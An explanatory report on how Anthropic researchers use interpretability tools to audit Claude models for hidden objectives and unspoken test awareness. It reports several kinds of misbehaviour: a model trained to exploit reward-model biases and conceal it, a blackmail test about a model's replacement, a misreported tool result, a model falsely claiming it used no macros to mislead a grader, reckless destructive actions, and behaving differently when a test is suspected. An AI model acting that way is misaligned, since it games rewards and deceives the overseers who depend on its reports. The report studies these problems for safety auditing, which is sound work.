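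Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, using an agent instead of human teams. The model had first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it did. To succeed, the auditor had to do more than list the model's odd habits. It had to discover that the model knew these preferences were errors in reward models and was exploiting them.

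The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had different combinations of other tools. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives success rates for audits without training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools | 12% to 15% |
| Only the first stage, which contained the invented study | Succeeded often | No benefit |
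| All stages | Lower than with the first stage alone | Improved |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some identified the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. NLAs did little to increase the number of habits the agent found, and mainly helped it infer the motive behind a habit.

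When the agent could search only the first stage of the training data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction in that setting. Access to the later stages as well made the search harder, because the agent assumed that the problem came from them and spent most of its time there. Searching the data works very well when a document explains the behaviour, but an ordinary model's motives may not come from any particular document.

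The agent's success rate rose substantially, from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, but it still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also changed the grading instructions from an earlier version of the audit to credit evidence from a model's internal states. This was reasonable, since the old instructions undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the kind of evidence that NLAs provide. And because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, it may have learned about the invented study from its own training.

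### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Claude Opus 4.6 had no planted secret, but it may have suspected during safety tests that it was being tested. This matters because a model might behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Researchers usually detect such suspicions only when the model writes them down.

In 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test but did not write this down. They chose 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an NLA description for each token, and flagged the transcript if another model judged that at least one description showed that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. For comparison, they did the same with transcripts from real use.

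In real coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% rate as a rough estimate of the noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

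The 5% threshold is less secure than it looks. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, although the low figure for Claude.ai is reassuring. Requiring only one description out of 50 also magnifies small differences. If each description had an independent chance *p* of wrongly suggesting a test, the method would flag a transcript with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

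This is 4% when *p* is 0.08% and 22% when *p* is 0.5%. An NLA that was slightly more likely to mention tests when the text looked like a benchmark could therefore produce a large difference between the groups.

### Three substitutes for a known answer

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believes, so the researchers made changes that ought to raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA results moved in the expected direction. The comparison between evaluations and real use was the first such test.

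The second was steering. They took the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matching ordinary prompt. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations increased the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the share. This happened even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.

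For the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results are consistent with NLAs detecting the model's suspicion, but each also has another possible explanation. Benchmark questions look different from real requests, and rewriting them changes how they look, so the NLA might recognise a benchmark from traces of the prompt in the activations even if Opus 4.6 suspected nothing. Steering avoids that problem because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added the testing vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so an NLA that could recognise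 this vector would pass this check even if it missed suspicions that arose naturally. It would help to have a text baseline, in which another copy of Opus 4.6 reads the same transcripts without the activations and judges whether the model seemed likely to suspect a test.

The researchers could also have asked the model, for example, whether the conversation came from an evaluation. They suggest that this might work too, but they prefer NLAs because a question could lead the model to connect clues it hadn't connected earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both concerns are legitimate, but asking would still have been informative. If Opus 4.6 had readily said that it suspected a test, this would have shown that it could report its suspicion but hadn't mentioned it. If it had denied this while the NLA continued to detect suspicion, it might have been misreporting. The existing evidence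 shows at most that the model didn't mention its suspicion, which is a much weaker finding than concealment.

### When the model said more than the NLA

The blackmail evaluation tests whether Opus 4.6 will use an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. In one transcript where the model chose not to blackmail him, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected suspicion of a test. This was the only evaluation in which the model wrote about being tested more than 5% of the time.

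Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response with several thousand. If a remark about being tested takes up 1% of the response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the NLA descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test either, so sampling isn't the whole explanation. Either the activations at those tokens no longer contained the suspicion, or the NLA couldn't express it. In either case, a low rate doesn't show that the model was unsuspecting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one evaluation with another, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that in 20% of cases the model believes it is being tested.

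### What an omission was for

Activations can help to decide between very different explanations for an omission. For example, Opus 4.6 reported 491 when its tool had returned 492. The model's instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately. The full transcript showed that the model had misreported the tool's result, but not whether it was trying to deceive the user or had trusted its own calculation, which was correct.

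The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the view that the model relied mainly on its own earlier result, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead the user. The conclusion that it had no plan to deceive still depends on the NLA descriptions and their timing.

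In the odd-number experiment, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. The NLA descriptions suggested that it knew about the reward, suspected a test of its alignment, and was still considering both kinds of number. Editing the supposed belief about the reward made it choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than a decoded word alone, but Šekrst and Geld's doubt that the edited state was a belief still applies.

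Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more worrying example in the training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. For one task, the model was told not to use macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. A reader can tell from the script that the statement is false, but not why the model included it. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the task and added the line to mislead the grader, but it wrote none of this reasoning down.

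### Words in the Jacobian lens

The word lists from the Jacobian lens have provided similar clues. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" for a model that catered to the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one that was inclined to write malicious code. An investigator who doesn't already know what the model has learned may miss the significance of such words, as the AuditBench agent did with the programming features.

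In alignment tests, the lens also showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output didn't state such thoughts. It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised a test. When the researchers erased the representations associated with this recognition, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it hadn't otherwise shown. This suggests that recognising a test can change what the model does, so its good behaviour in a test may partly depend on knowing that it is in one. That is more informative for an auditor than another estimate of how often the model suspects a test.

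### Current practice

Anthropic has begun using such methods in its pre-release assessments. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders as practical tools. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal states indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. Both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 often recognised tests or thought about how they would be graded, and they didn't always say so. Mythos 5's written reasoning was also harder to interpret than that of earlier models, which makes it riskier for auditors to rely on what a model writes.

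The most prominent alignment result for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, comes from observing its behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. If Opus 5.5 recognises simulated scenarios as readily as earlier models seem to, its audit score may partly measure how it behaves when it suspects a test.

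Outsiders can check some of this evidence better than the rest. Cywiński et al. and Sheshadri et al. built their model organisms on open models and released them, so anyone can repeat the experiments, although both groups include Anthropic researchers. The findings about what Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 left unmentioned come from Anthropic's study of its own models, which outsiders can't repeat. In the hidden-objective audit, one Claude model investigated and another graded the reports, so both may miss the same things.

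Outside evaluations of a new model may not cover these questions. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release (METR, 2026). It examined how much the model might speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment, so the evaluation offers no independent support for the low risk rating.
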